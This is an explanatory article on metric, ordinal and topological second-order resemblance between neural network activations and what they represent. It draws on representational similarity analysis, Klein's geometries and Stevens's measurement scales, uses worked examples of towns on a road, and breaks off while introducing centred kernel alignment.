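# Metric, ordinal and topological second-order resemblance between neural activations and what they represent

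## What second-order resemblance is and how it can be partial

Cognitive scientists and AI researchers often explain what a system does by supposing that something inside it stands for something outside it. For example, they might say that a rat finds its way home because certain brain cells stand for places, or that a language model answers a question about Paris because some pattern of activity in it stands for Paris. Philosophers call the inner state a representation, and its content is what it stands for. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* sorts the usual explanations of why a representation has its content into informational accounts (the state carries information about the thing), causal accounts (the thing causes the state) and resemblance accounts (the state is like the thing).

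Resemblance can be first-order, where two things share properties, or more abstract. A scale model of a house has first-order resemblance to the house because they share properties such as their proportions and number of windows. This kind of resemblance explains fairly well how portraits and sculptures represent things, but it explains representation in brains and neural networks badly. Nothing in the head turns red and round when somebody sees a tomato, and the state of a network is a list of numbers, which has no colour. Even a tiny red copy would not help much, because something would still have to recognise the copy as a tomato. *Renewing the respect for similarity* argues for this reason that first-order resemblance only postpones the problem.

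Second-order resemblance requires only that the relations among representations match the relations among the things they represent, so the representations don't need to share properties with those things. For example, an old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two bonded metals that bends more as the air warms. Curvature and temperature are different properties, but the curvatures have the same order as the temperatures.

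### The shapes of states

Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman reported the classic experiment on second-order resemblance in *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970). They asked people to rank all 105 pairs of fifteen US states by how similar the two states' shapes were. People saw only the states' names in one condition, so they had to rely on memory, and saw the outlines in the other. The two rankings were much the same, and both followed visible features of the shapes.

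Shepard and Chipman concluded that psychologists should study how internal representations relate to one another, rather than look for likeness between a single object and its representation. The internal representation of a square, they wrote, "need not itself be square", but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

Shepard and Chipman compared two sets of judgements and never measured an internal state. People in the names-only condition might have recalled verbal facts ("Colorado is a rectangle") without consulting a mental picture. That would be a problem for a theory of mental pictures, but much less of a problem for second-order resemblance, which implies nothing about the physical form of the inner states. Because people supplied rankings, the raw data show only that the order of the similarities agreed, and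 any claim about their sizes needs a further argument.

### From judgements to activations

Researchers who study neural networks can read the internal states directly instead of relying on judgements. Each unit in a network layer outputs a number for each input. The layer's activation space has one axis per unit, and each input is a point in that space. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region in the same way, with one axis per neuron, and hold that the geometry of the points "defines the nature of the representation". The target is the set of things that somebody claims the activations represent, together with the relations among those things.

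Two such spaces are hard to compare point by point because a unit in one network has no obvious counterpart among a monkey's neurons, or even in a second network. *Representational similarity analysis* (Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method of that name, RSA, to avoid this correspondence problem. RSA compares distances inside one system with distances inside the other, so nobody has to decide which unit corresponds to which neuron.

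In the basic procedure, a researcher presents a set of items to the system and records the activation pattern for each. She then calculates the distance between the patterns for every pair of items and enters the results in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the most basic type as a square, symmetric table with the same items along both sides and zeros down the diagonal, because each item is at no distance from itself. She builds a second such table from another network, a brain region, people's judgements or a description of the items themselves, and correlates the two.

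Researchers choose two formulas in this procedure, the dissimilarity measure and the comparator. The dissimilarity measure turns two activation patterns into one entry of the table. Kriegeskorte and Kievit name one minus the Pearson correlation, which ignores the overall level of activity, as a popular choice, and Euclidean (straight-line) distance as another. The comparator turns two tables into one score. Pearson correlation measures how closely the entries of the two tables fit a straight line when plotted against each other, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. Kriegeskorte and Kievit say that researchers often use the rank correlation when they cannot assume a linear relationship. To test the score against chance, researchers shuffle the item labels many times and compare the score with the resulting correlations.

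In an invented example, four towns, A, B, C and D, stand on a straight road at kilometres 0, 10, 30 and 70. In Layer 1 of a network, which has two units, they produce the activations (0, 0), (3, 4), (9, 12) and (21, 28). The Euclidean distance between the first two activations is 5, and the column for Layer 1 lists the distance for each pair of towns. Two other layers give different distances. Each column lists the entries on one side of the diagonal of a dissimilarity matrix. The remaining entries add no information, because the matrix is symmetric and its diagonal is zero.

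| Pair of towns | Target (km) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| A–C | 30 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| A–D | 70 | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| B–C | 20 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| B–D | 60 | 30 | 21 | 3 |
| C–D | 40 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| *Pearson correlation with target* | | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.25 |
| *Spearman correlation with target* | | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.14 |

RSA tests for more than whether activity carries information. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a functional imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger of how the human brain responds to colour. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the patterns for each colour clustered tightly enough for an observer to decode the colour, but the clusters were not arranged as the colours are in perception. In V4, a later visual area that also carried information about colour, the clusters did have the perceptual arrangement, so only V4 resembled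 perceived colour at second order.

### O'Brien's definition

The philosopher Gerard O'Brien has defined second-order resemblance exactly, and O'Brien and Opie (2004) discuss it at greater length in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*. The definition starts from two systems. The first, (*V*, *R*<sub>V</sub>), consists of a set *V* of representing objects, or vehicles, and a set *R*<sub>V</sub> of relations among them. The second, (*O*, *R*<sub>O</sub>), consists of the objects to be represented and their relations. The relations may be spatial, causal, structural or inferential.

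The two systems resemble each other at second order if some of the vehicles can be paired with objects, and some of the relations among vehicles with relations in *R*<sub>O</sub>, in a way that meets two conditions. First, no two vehicles share an object and no two relations share a partner. Second, whenever a paired relation holds among paired vehicles, its partner holds among the corresponding objects.

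In the road example, the vehicles are the four activation patterns and the objects are the four towns. The relation "x is farther from y than from z" among patterns can be paired with the same comparison in kilometres among towns. In Layer 1, the pattern for B is farther from the pattern for D than from the pattern for C, and town B is farther from D than from C. The paired relations can be of different kinds, such as distance in activation space and distance along a road, because the definition requires only that one hold wherever the other does.

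The word "some" makes this a weak condition, and O'Brien defines two stronger ones. A homomorphism maps every vehicle to some object and preserves all the relations defined on the vehicles. An isomorphism is also one-to-one and pairs every object with a vehicle, so the two systems have identical relational organisation.

A good street map is homomorphic to its town because every mark on it corresponds to something in the town and the marks stand in the right spatial relations. It is not isomorphic because it omits some things in the town, such as lamp-posts. If the map also shows a church in the wrong place, or a decorative sea monster that corresponds to nothing, it has only the weakest kind of second-order resemblance to the town, though a visitor may still be able to use it to find the station. O'Brien notes that philosophers writing about second-order resemblance have often concentrated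 on isomorphism, and he expects that representation will generally need something weaker.

That seems right, but the condition is very weak. Two systems satisfy it if a couple of objects in one stand in some relation and a couple of objects in the other stand in a relation that someone can pair with it, so almost any two things resemble each other in this sense. A claim of partial resemblance is informative only if it specifies which objects and relations match.

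### Grade and degree

A claim of second-order resemblance needs to specify two separate things, its grade and its degree. The grade is the kind of relation that has to match, which can be distances, the rank order of distances, or connections. The degree is how many items the match covers and how closely it holds for them.

O'Brien's ladder ranks resemblances by degree. A higher rung means covering more of the objects and more of the relations the theorist has included in *R*<sub>V</sub>, but the ladder doesn't determine which relations to include. For example, a diagram of an underground railway is isomorphic to the network, and so on the top rung, if the only relation of interest is "next stop on the same line". It does poorly if the relations are distances in metres, since designers usually enlarge the crowded centre and shrink the suburbs.

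Layer 1 matches the road at the metric grade because all its distances are the road distances in kilometres scaled by the same factor, one half. Layer 2 matches only at the ordinal grade. Its distances have the same order from smallest to largest as the road's, but not the same proportions. On the road, the stretch from B to C is twice as long as the stretch from A to B, while in Layer 2 the two distances are 7 and 6. If a further layer placed the four towns along a line at 0, 20, 30 and 34, the order of the distances would be wrong too, because C and D would be the closest pair instead of A and B. The towns would still be in the right sequence, so the layer would still match at the topological grade, which concerns what connects to what and ignores stretching and bending. With finitely many items, researchers usually test neighbourhood structure as a stand-in for topology, meaning which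 items lie near which at some chosen scale.

A higher grade of resemblance implies the lower ones. Multiplying all distances by the same factor keeps their order, so a metric match is also an ordinal one. If the order of all the distances matches, every item keeps its nearest neighbours. One can also characterise a grade by which changes to an activation space, such as rotation or uneven stretching, preserve it.

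Layer 3 fails in another way. Its distances between A, B and C are exactly half those on the road, which is a perfect metric match, but it wrongly places town D between B and C. The match has the highest possible grade but a poor degree, because it excludes one of the four towns.

The scores in the last two rows of the table do not separate these cases well. Layer 2 has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the road, which looks like a metric match with a little noise, though its proportions are quite wrong. Layer 3 scores −0.25 although half of its entries are exactly right, because the one misplaced town is in three of the six pairs. Real studies use many more than four items, but a single number of this kind still mixes grade with degree, so a reader who has only the number cannot tell a slightly noisy match from a systematically distorted one.

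### What a content claim adds

Everything so far concerns similarity between two sets of numbers. Even a perfect correlation does not establish that Layer 1 is *about* the road, which is a claim about its content.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard reasons why resemblance is not enough for representation in *Languages of Art*. Everything resembles itself, but few things represent themselves. Resemblance also runs both ways, whereas a portrait represents the Duke of Wellington and the Duke does not represent the portrait. And cars from one assembly line closely resemble each other, but none is a picture of another. Goodman's objections to ordinary resemblance also apply to second-order resemblance. For example, the road resembles Layer 1 exactly as much as Layer 1 resembles the road.

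Second-order resemblance is also too abstract to determine, on its own, what a layer represents. Four appointments on days 0, 10, 30 and 70 of a calendar have the same pattern of distances as the four towns, and so do four suitably spaced prices. Layer 1 matches all of these equally well, so the correlation gives no reason to think it represents the towns rather than the appointments or the prices.

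O'Brien answers that representation involves a vehicle, an object and an interpretation, which is ultimately a change in how the system is disposed to behave towards the object. The bent strip in a thermostat switches the heating on and off, and the heating warms the air in the room. On his account, this behaviour makes the strip represent air temperature rather than the many other things that share its structure. The resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature stands for.

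Many philosophers hold a related view, that exploiting a correspondence is one of the key features that turn a mechanism into a representation (Artiga 2026 lists a good number of them). For example, some bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these point the bacteria towards magnetic north, which also takes them down into deeper water, where there is little oxygen. Magnetic north has no effect on the oxygen, but the bacterium survives by using the correspondence between them. A dead bacterium lines up with the field in the same way, but nothing exploits the alignment any more. The living and the dead cell would get the same RSA score. Finding out whether a network exploits a correspondence requires changing its activations and checking whether its behaviour towards the target changes accordingly.

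Philosophers dispute whether similar structure could ever amount to the same content. But if O'Brien is right about the division of labour, the grade of a resemblance limits how precise the content can be. Suppose the network uses Layer 2 to answer questions about the road. The ordinal match could then let the layer represent that D is farther from C than A is (40 kilometres against 30), but not that D is a third farther.

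## How allowed transformations define a grade

One can define a grade by the changes to an activation space that preserve a match. Mathematicians and psychologists have both defined structures by listing the changes that preserve them.

### Klein's geometries

In the nineteenth century geometry split into several theories that developed almost independently. Ordinary geometry studies lengths and angles, while projective geometry studies the features a figure shares with its shadow, which may have quite different lengths and angles. Felix Klein (1872), in *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry*, proposed a single principle that covers them all. Each geometry has a group of transformations and studies the properties that no transformation in the group changes. A set of transformations is a group if it contains the reverse of each member and the result of doing one member after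 another.

For ordinary geometry, Klein's group consists of shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of size, in any combination. These transformations preserve a triangle's angles and the ratios between its sides, so Klein counts both as geometric properties. They can change its position and the lengths of its sides, so he does not count those.

Klein thought the choice of group "quite arbitrary", and held that every choice gives an equally legitimate kind of geometry. But allowing more transformations leaves fewer properties unchanged. Klein explained that a lost property can be recovered by fixing an additional object. If a sheet of paper can be turned freely, for example, nothing on it is north of anything else. With an arrow drawn on it, though, "further along in the direction of the arrow" means the same thing whichever way the sheet lies. By Klein's principle, adding the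 arrow to the figure is equivalent to allowing only the transformations that leave the arrow where it is. Several formulas for comparing activation patterns work by fixing an object in this way.

The scheme extends to topology. The mathematician Richard Courant, quoted in *Klein vs Mehrtens* (2018), listed topology among the geometries it covers and compared the scheme's importance for geometry to that of the periodic table for chemistry. According to the philosopher Patrick Suppes's *Representation Theory and the Analysis of Structure* (1988), a relation between points is Euclidean if every Euclidean motion preserves it, and topological if every homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse) preserves it. Homeomorphisms can bend and stretch a space but cannot tear it or glue parts together.

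### Stevens's scales

Psychologists arrived at a similar idea while arguing about whether anyone can measure a sensation, such as how loud a tone seems. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee on the question in 1932, and after seven years its members still disagreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) argued that the dispute was really about the meaning of "measurement". In his view, measuring is assigning numbers to things by a rule, and different rules produce different kinds of scale. We can identify a scale's kind by asking which changes to the numbers would leave them fit for their purpose.

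Stevens distinguished four kinds of scale. On a nominal scale, such as the numbers on footballers' shirts, the numbers are only labels, so one can swap them at will. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, one can replace the numbers in any way that keeps their order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, one can multiply by a positive constant and add any constant, *x′* = *ax* + *b*, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, such as length, one can only multiply by a positive constant, *x′* = *ax*, as when converting inches to feet. As in Klein's geometries, the more freely one can change the numbers, the fewer facts one can express with them. For example, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

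Stevens concluded from this that, strictly speaking, the mean should not be used on an ordinal scale. The median item stays the median under any order-preserving change, but the item at the mean stays there only under linear changes. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states the general rule that one should use only statistics that do not vary between equally legitimate ways of assigning the numbers.

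Suppes applies the same criterion to statements, which have empirical meaning only if the allowed transformations cannot change whether they are true. He imagines a psychologist whose test can only rank people, and who divides each person's score by their age. A seven-year-old who scores 3 then ranks below a twelve-year-old who scores 7, because 3/7 is less than 7/12. But the test only ranks people, so giving the seven-year-old a 6 instead of a 3 would record the same facts, and 6/7 is more than 7/12.

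The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson criticise Stevens's typology in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, arguing that its users ignore both the objections of Stevens's contemporaries and several decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that taking means of ordinal data often leads to useful results. It is therefore doubtful that his rule about which statistics suit each scale should be treated as a prohibition, but the grades depend only on his definition of a scale by its allowed transformations.

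Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, point out that nobody can determine the type of a scale from its numbers alone. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 might be shirt numbers, finishing positions in a race or lengths in metres, and which changes to them are harmless depends on what they are meant to record. Similarly, a researcher cannot tell from a layer's activations alone which transformations of them are harmless, so anyone who picks a measure is already assuming an answer.

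The grades apply Stevens's classification of measurement scales to the distances in a dissimilarity matrix. At the metric grade, the distances are on a ratio scale, which allows multiplying them all by the same factor. At the ordinal grade, they are on an ordinal scale, which allows any order-preserving change. An interval scale falls between the two and also allows adding a constant to every distance. Some comparators, such as the Pearson correlation, assume an interval scale.

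### Five classes of transformation

Researchers who compare networks usually apply the transformations to the activation space. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the measures in use and records which transformations each one ignores. It defines a measure as invariant to a class of transformations if the score stays the same when each network's activations undergo any transformation in the class, not necessarily the same one for both networks.

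The first four rows of the table follow their survey, and the last comes from topology. Here *x* is the pattern of activations that one input produces.

| Transformation | Formula | What it preserves | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation of units | *x* ↦ *Px*, where *P* reorders the entries | All distances and angles, and the list of values in each pattern | Which unit has which value |
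| Rotation and reflection | *x* ↦ *Qx*, where *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I* | All distances and angles | The values themselves |
| Rotation and reflection with uniform scaling | *x* ↦ *aQx*, where *a* > 0 | Angles, ratios of distances, order of distances | Absolute distances |
| Any invertible linear map | *x* ↦ *Ax*, where *A* has an inverse | Straight lines, parallels, proportions along any one line | Angles, order of distances |
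| Any continuous map with a continuous inverse | *x* ↦ *h*(*x*) | Connections, holes, the sequence of points along a curve | Straightness, proportions, order of distances |

Each row includes all the transformations in the row above it. Swapping two units, for example, is a reflection. One can also combine any of them with a shift, *x* ↦ *x* + *b*, which moves every pattern by the same amount. Shifts preserve all distances between patterns but change the angles between them as seen from the origin.

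With few inputs, the last two rows preserve much less than the table suggests. Four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a pyramid, and an invertible linear map plus a shift can turn any such pyramid into any other. Klabunde and colleagues note that, more generally, when a layer has more units than there are inputs, a measure invariant to such maps treats all full-rank representations (roughly, those with no redundant inputs) as equivalent.

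Continuous deformations are even more permissive. In a space of two or more dimensions, they can move any four distinct points to any other four, so topology does not constrain four isolated points in a layer. It does constrain the whole road on which four towns stand, because continuous deformations preserve the order of the towns along it. This is why researchers who have only a finite sample fall back on neighbourhood structure.

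### Three networks and one road

The road with towns A, B, C and D is now the target for three new networks. In units of ten kilometres, the towns are at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7.

Network 1 has two units and places the towns at (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6), (3.6, 4.8) and (8.4, 11.2). This is the road at double size, rotated to run diagonally between the axes.

Network 2 has three units and places the towns at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, √2, 0) and (1, √2, 2). The route from A to D runs along the first axis, then the second, then the third, with a right angle at each turn.

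Network 3 keeps the towns on a straight line but puts them at 0, 4, 5 and 7. One could get this arrangement by stretching the road between A and B to four times its length and shrinking the road beyond B to half its length.

The table gives the Euclidean distances, with the pairs in order of their distance on the road.

| Pair of towns | Target | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
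| A–B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B–C | 2 | 4 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |
| A–C | 3 | 6 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 5 |
| C–D | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B–D | 6 | 12 | √6 ≈ 2.45 | 3 |
| A–D | 7 | 14 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 7 |

Network 1 matches the road at the metric grade, because its distances all differ from the road's by the same factor of two. In Network 2 each distance is the square root of the distance on the road. The distances in its column still increase from top to bottom, so it matches at the ordinal grade, but the towns no longer lie on a straight line. On the real road, the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to the distance from A to C (1 + 2 = 3). In Network 2 they add up to 2.41, while the direct distance from A to C is 1.73. Network 3 has the towns in the right sequence, but B and C are now the closest pair, and A and B are further apart than C and D.

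Suppes's test for statements separates the three networks in the same way. "A is seven times as far from D as from B" is true of the road and of Network 1, but the ratio is 2.65 in Network 2 and 1.75 in Network 3. "C is further from D than A is from B" is true of the road and of Networks 1 and 2, and false of Network 3. "The road from A to D passes B and then C" is true of all three, if each network represents the road between neighbouring towns by the straight segment joining their points.

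### Where the ordinal grade fits

Of the five nested classes of transformation, the metric grade corresponds to rotation and reflection with uniform scaling, and the topological grade corresponds to continuous maps with a continuous inverse. The ordinal grade does not correspond to the invertible linear maps, even though they lie between those two classes.

Suppose two inputs are 1 apart along the first axis of an activation space, and another two are 1.2 apart along the second axis. Stretching the first axis by a factor of three is an invertible linear map. It turns the distance of 1 into 3 and leaves the 1.2 unchanged, so the closer pair becomes the more distant one. Linear maps can therefore destroy an ordinal match. They also cannot produce every ordinal match, so neither class of transformations contains the other. For example, no linear map can turn the road into Network 2, because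 linear maps take straight lines to straight lines.

The difference arises because the transformations in the table move the points, which changes the distances. The ordinal grade instead allows us to change the distances directly. We may replace every distance *d* with *g*(*d*), where *g* is any increasing function, as long as some arrangement of points has the new distances. Taking square roots of the road's distances works and gives Network 2. Squaring is also increasing for non-negative numbers, as Suppes and Zinnes note, but it would put A 1 from B, B 4 from C, and A 9 from C. No three points can be arranged that way, because the direct route from A to C would be longer than the route through B.

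Moreover, no class of transformations of a whole plane corresponds to the ordinal grade. A map from the plane to itself that kept the order of all distances, ties included, would turn any tiling by equilateral triangles into another such tiling, perhaps rotated, reflected or of a different size. Since the tiles can be arbitrarily small, the map could only be a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling, possibly with a shift. An ordinal match across the whole plane would therefore also be a metric match. The two grades can differ when there are few items, so that points can move without changing the order of the distances, or when the network can bend the items into extra dimensions, as Network 2 does.

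For items on a line, the ordinal grade closely resembles what Suppes and Zinnes call a hyperordinal scale in measurement theory. The transformations allowed on this scale preserve the order of the numbers and the order of the differences between them. In their example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 1, 2, 5 and 15. The original numbers have the same spacing as the four towns. The new distances, in the order of the table, are 1, 3, 4, 10, 13 and 14, so a network that placed the towns at these new positions would match the road at the ordinal grade while keeping them on a straight line.

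Network 3 also places the towns on a line, but it preserves only their sequence. In Stevens's terms, this puts the *positions* on an ordinal scale. Ordinal resemblance, however, requires the order of the *distances* to match, and in Network 3 it does not.

### What the dissimilarity measure discards

RSA discards information twice, first in the dissimilarity measure and then in the comparator. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate choices and lists several options for each. The comparator cannot restore information that the dissimilarity measure removed, so the choice of measure limits which grades a study can test.

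Four measures are common. In the table, *x* and *y* are the patterns for two inputs, and Σ is the noise covariance matrix, with the variance of each unit on its diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere.

| Dissimilarity measure | Formula | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | ‖*x* − *y*‖ | Shifts, rotations and reflections |
| Cosine distance | 1 − *x*·*y* / (‖*x*‖‖*y*‖) | Rotations and reflections about the origin; making any single pattern longer or shorter |
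| Correlation distance | 1 − *r*, where *r* is the Pearson correlation of *x* and *y* across units | Permutations of units; making any single pattern longer or shorter; adding one number to all units of a single pattern |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((*x* − *y*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *y*)) | Shifts; invertible linear maps, if the noise goes through the same map |

Euclidean distance does not change under rotation, so the matrix for Network 1 would be the same if one unit tracked position along the road and the other stayed silent. The distances keep everything the metric grade requires but lose all information about which units do what.

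Many researchers use squared Euclidean distance instead. Squaring doesn't change which transformations the measure ignores, but it does change which network matches the road. The squared distances in Network 2 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, exactly the distances on the road. They match because each leg of the route is at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the legs add up as lengths do along a straight line. The squared distances in Network 1 are 4, 16, 36, 64, 144 and 196, which are not proportional to the road's. A researcher who compared squared distances in the networks with unsquared distances on the road would conclude that Network 2 was a perfect metric match and Network 1 was not.

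If she squared the road distances too, Network 1 would match again and Network 2 would not. Choosing a measure is easy for a road, where everybody agrees what a kilometre is, but harder for human similarity ratings, since nobody knows in advance whether the ratings track a distance, its square or some other function of it. A metric match is always relative to a dissimilarity measure, so a claim to have found one should specify the measure used for the activations and the one used for what they represent.

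Two measures with the same invariances can thus disagree, because invariances only determine which representations count as identical. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023) compared eleven language models, each with roughly seven billion parameters, using four measures that all ignore rotation and uniform scaling. The average rank correlation between the measures' results was only 0.35 on a set of commonsense questions and 0.65 on a set of programming tasks.

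**Cosine distance** depends only on the angle between two patterns, so it doesn't change when individual patterns change length or the whole space is rotated. In Network 1, for example, B, C and D all lie in the same direction from the origin, so the cosine distances between them are zero. A lies at the origin, where cosine distance is undefined.

Suppose that Network 1 also has a third unit whose activation is 1 for every town. This shifts all four points equally, so it leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged, but it changes the cosine distances. The cosine distance is now 0.55 between A and B but only 0.004 between C and D, which are four times as far apart on the road. The angle from A still increases from B to C to D, so the towns remain in sequence, but the order of the distances is lost. The same activations are therefore a perfect metric match under Euclidean distance and at best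 a topological match under cosine distance.

**Correlation distance** is cosine distance computed after subtracting each pattern's mean across units. Researchers often want to ignore the mean because it may reflect how strongly a stimulus excites a brain region as a whole. But removing it makes the measure depend on the choice of axes.

The patterns (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) have a correlation distance of 1.5. Rotating the space in the plane of the first two units can turn them into (3, 4, 0) and (−4, 3, 0). The Euclidean distance between them is still √50 and the cosine distance is still 1, but the correlation distance falls to 0.84.

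Klein's principle about fixed objects explains this. Subtracting the mean deletes one direction from the activation space, the one in which all units rise by the same amount. That direction is like the arrow on the sheet of paper. Reordering the units leaves it where it is, but most rotations move it and so change which part of each pattern the formula deletes. Klabunde and colleagues accordingly list default RSA as not invariant to rotation, and add that its invariances depend on the function that produces the entries of the matrix. An RSA result based on correlation distance is therefore not a finding about the geometry of the activations independent of the individual units.

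**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far apart two patterns are relative to the noise. *Representational models* explains that researchers can calculate it by rescaling the space so that the noise has the same size in every direction and then taking the Euclidean distance. In the earlier example, two pairs of inputs are at distances 1 and 1.2. If each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, stretching the first axis by three triples the first distance but also triples the noise in that direction. Relative to the noise, the distances are still 1 and 1.2, so their order doesn't change.

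The same holds for every invertible linear map *A*. The map turns *x* − *y* into *A*(*x* − *y*) and Σ into *A*Σ*A*ᵀ, so the expression under the square root becomes (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*A*ᵀ(*A*Σ*A*ᵀ)⁻¹*A*(*x* − *y*), where the *A*s cancel. Klein's principle applies here too. Linear maps generally change distances, but they preserve distances relative to a fixed object, here the cloud of noise, if the same map is applied to both the object and the points.

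The condition on the noise does not always hold. Noise from the recording equipment enters after the stretch, so it stays the same size while the first distance triples, and the order reverses as before. An artificial network may have no noise, because it can give identical activations every time it receives the same input. A researcher then has to replace Σ with something else, such as the spread of the patterns across inputs. For the four towns in Network 2, this would make all six distances equal, because a linear map can turn that pyramid into a regular one. The order of the distances, which Network 2 had right, would be lost.

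Noise also affects the type of scale the distances are on. Random errors increase the squared distance between two patterns on average, because squared errors cannot cancel out. If each of Network 2's three units had independent noise with a variance of 0.5, every squared distance would increase by 3 on average, so 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 would become 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The order and the differences would stay the same, but A–D would be two and a half times A–B instead of seven times. In Stevens's terms, the noise would turn a ratio scale into an interval scale. If some inputs produce noisier patterns than others, the added amounts differ, and even the order may be wrong.

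Schütt and colleagues recommend cross-validation as a remedy. The researcher records each pattern at least twice, takes the difference between *x* and *y* in each of two recordings, and multiplies the two differences instead of squaring one. Independent errors then cancel on average, so a pair of identical patterns gets an average score of zero, though single estimates can be negative. Combined with the noise rescaling, this gives what neuroscientists call the crossnobis estimator. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* uses such estimates for images of brain activity and notes that they are on a ratio scale, unlike correlation distances.

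However, the quantity on that ratio scale is squared distance. If noise were equal and independent across units, comparing crossnobis estimates with plain road distances would show a metric match in Network 2 but not in Network 1.

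## Matching distances: the metric grade

A match at the metric grade requires every distance in the network to be the same multiple of the corresponding distance in the target. Four towns have six pairwise distances. The first fixes the multiple, and the match fails if any of the other five has a different one.

A metric match preserves the ratios of the distances as well as their order, so anyone who knows these ratios and learns that A and B are 10 kilometres apart can work out all the other distances. It also preserves betweenness, because if the distances A–B and B–C add up to the distance A–C, they still do when all three are multiplied by the same factor. Straight lines are therefore preserved too, since items form a straight line if, of any three, one lies between the other two.

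Straightness and betweenness don't require a metric match, because any invertible linear map preserves them, even one that stretches a space along a single axis and so reverses the order of some distances. Some popular methods for comparing networks are unaffected by this kind of stretching, so they test for less than a metric match.

Activations rarely match a target exactly, so researchers use scores that equal 1 for a perfect match and fall as the match gets worse. Different scores usually reach 1 in the same cases, but they can differ a lot when the match is imperfect.

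### Comparing two tables of distances

The most direct test treats two dissimilarity matrices as two lists of numbers, *d* and *e*, with one entry per pair of items. The cosine comparator is

cosine = Σ*de* / √(Σ*d*² × Σ*e*²).

The cosine comparator equals 1 exactly when one list of distances is a positive multiple of the other, which is the condition for a metric match. It differs from cosine *distance*, which compares two activation patterns. The Pearson comparator uses the same formula after subtracting each list's mean from its entries.

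Because of that subtraction, the Pearson comparator treats the distances as an interval scale, which is slightly too lenient for the metric grade. For example, a network with three units could place the towns with every distance one unit longer than on the road: 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The Pearson score would be exactly 1, but A would be four times as far from D as from B instead of seven times, and B would no longer lie between A and C. The cosine score would be 0.996. Pearson's leniency helps only if noise has added a constant to all the entries.

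Of the three networks from the previous section, Network 1 enlarges and rotates the road, Network 2 bends it at right angles at B and C, and Network 3 keeps it straight but changes the spacing. Network 1's distances are all double the road's, so both comparators give it a score of 1.

For the others, the Pearson score is the sum of the products of the deviations from their means, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. The road's six distances have a mean of 3.83 and a sum of squared deviations of 26.83.

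- Network 2: 7.15 / √(26.83 × 1.94) = 0.99
- Network 3: 11.67 / √(26.83 × 23.33) = 0.47

Network 2 scores so high because its distances are the square roots of the road distances, and the square root curve is fairly straight between 1 and 7. As with Layer 2 earlier, the score is high even though the proportions are quite wrong.

Network 2 scores 0.98 on the cosine comparator and Network 3 scores 0.88. Network 3's score is high for a network that puts B and C closest together, partly because distances are never negative, so any two lists of them overlap to some extent.

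### Rotating one space onto the other

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis compares the points themselves. It finds the rotation or reflection that brings one network's points as close as possible to the other's, then measures how far apart they still are.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) sets out one version. Let *X* and *Y* be matrices of activations with one row per input and one column per unit. The researcher first centres each matrix by subtracting from each column its mean, so that both clouds of points have their centre at the origin. She then divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives both clouds the same overall size. Next, she finds the best rotation *R* from the singular value decomposition *Y*ᵀ*X* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. The best choice is *R* = *UV*ᵀ.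 The score is

1 − ‖*X* − *YR*‖² / (‖*X*‖² + ‖*YR*‖²).

Because both clouds have size 1, this simplifies to the sum of the singular values, the diagonal entries of Σ. If one system has fewer units, as the road does with its single coordinate, she can add columns of zeros.

On the road, the towns' centred positions are −2.75, −1.75, 0.25 and 4.25, and their squares sum to 28.75. Multiplying these positions by each unit's activations and summing gives 2.75, 6.36 and 8.50 for Network 2's three units. Before normalisation, the only non-zero singular value is the square root of the sum of these three numbers' squares, 10.97. The squares of Network 2's centred activations sum to 5.75, so its score is 10.97 / √(28.75 × 5.75) = 0.85. Network 3's score is 24 / √(28.75 × 26) = 0.88. Procrustes thus ranks the two networks in the opposite order from both comparators.

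### Centred kernel alignment

Linear CKA, the most widely used of these measures in machine learning, uses inner products instead of distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) proposed it for comparing networks.

It also starts by centring the columns of *X* and *Y*. Like cosine distances, inner products depend on where the origin is, and centring removes that dependence.

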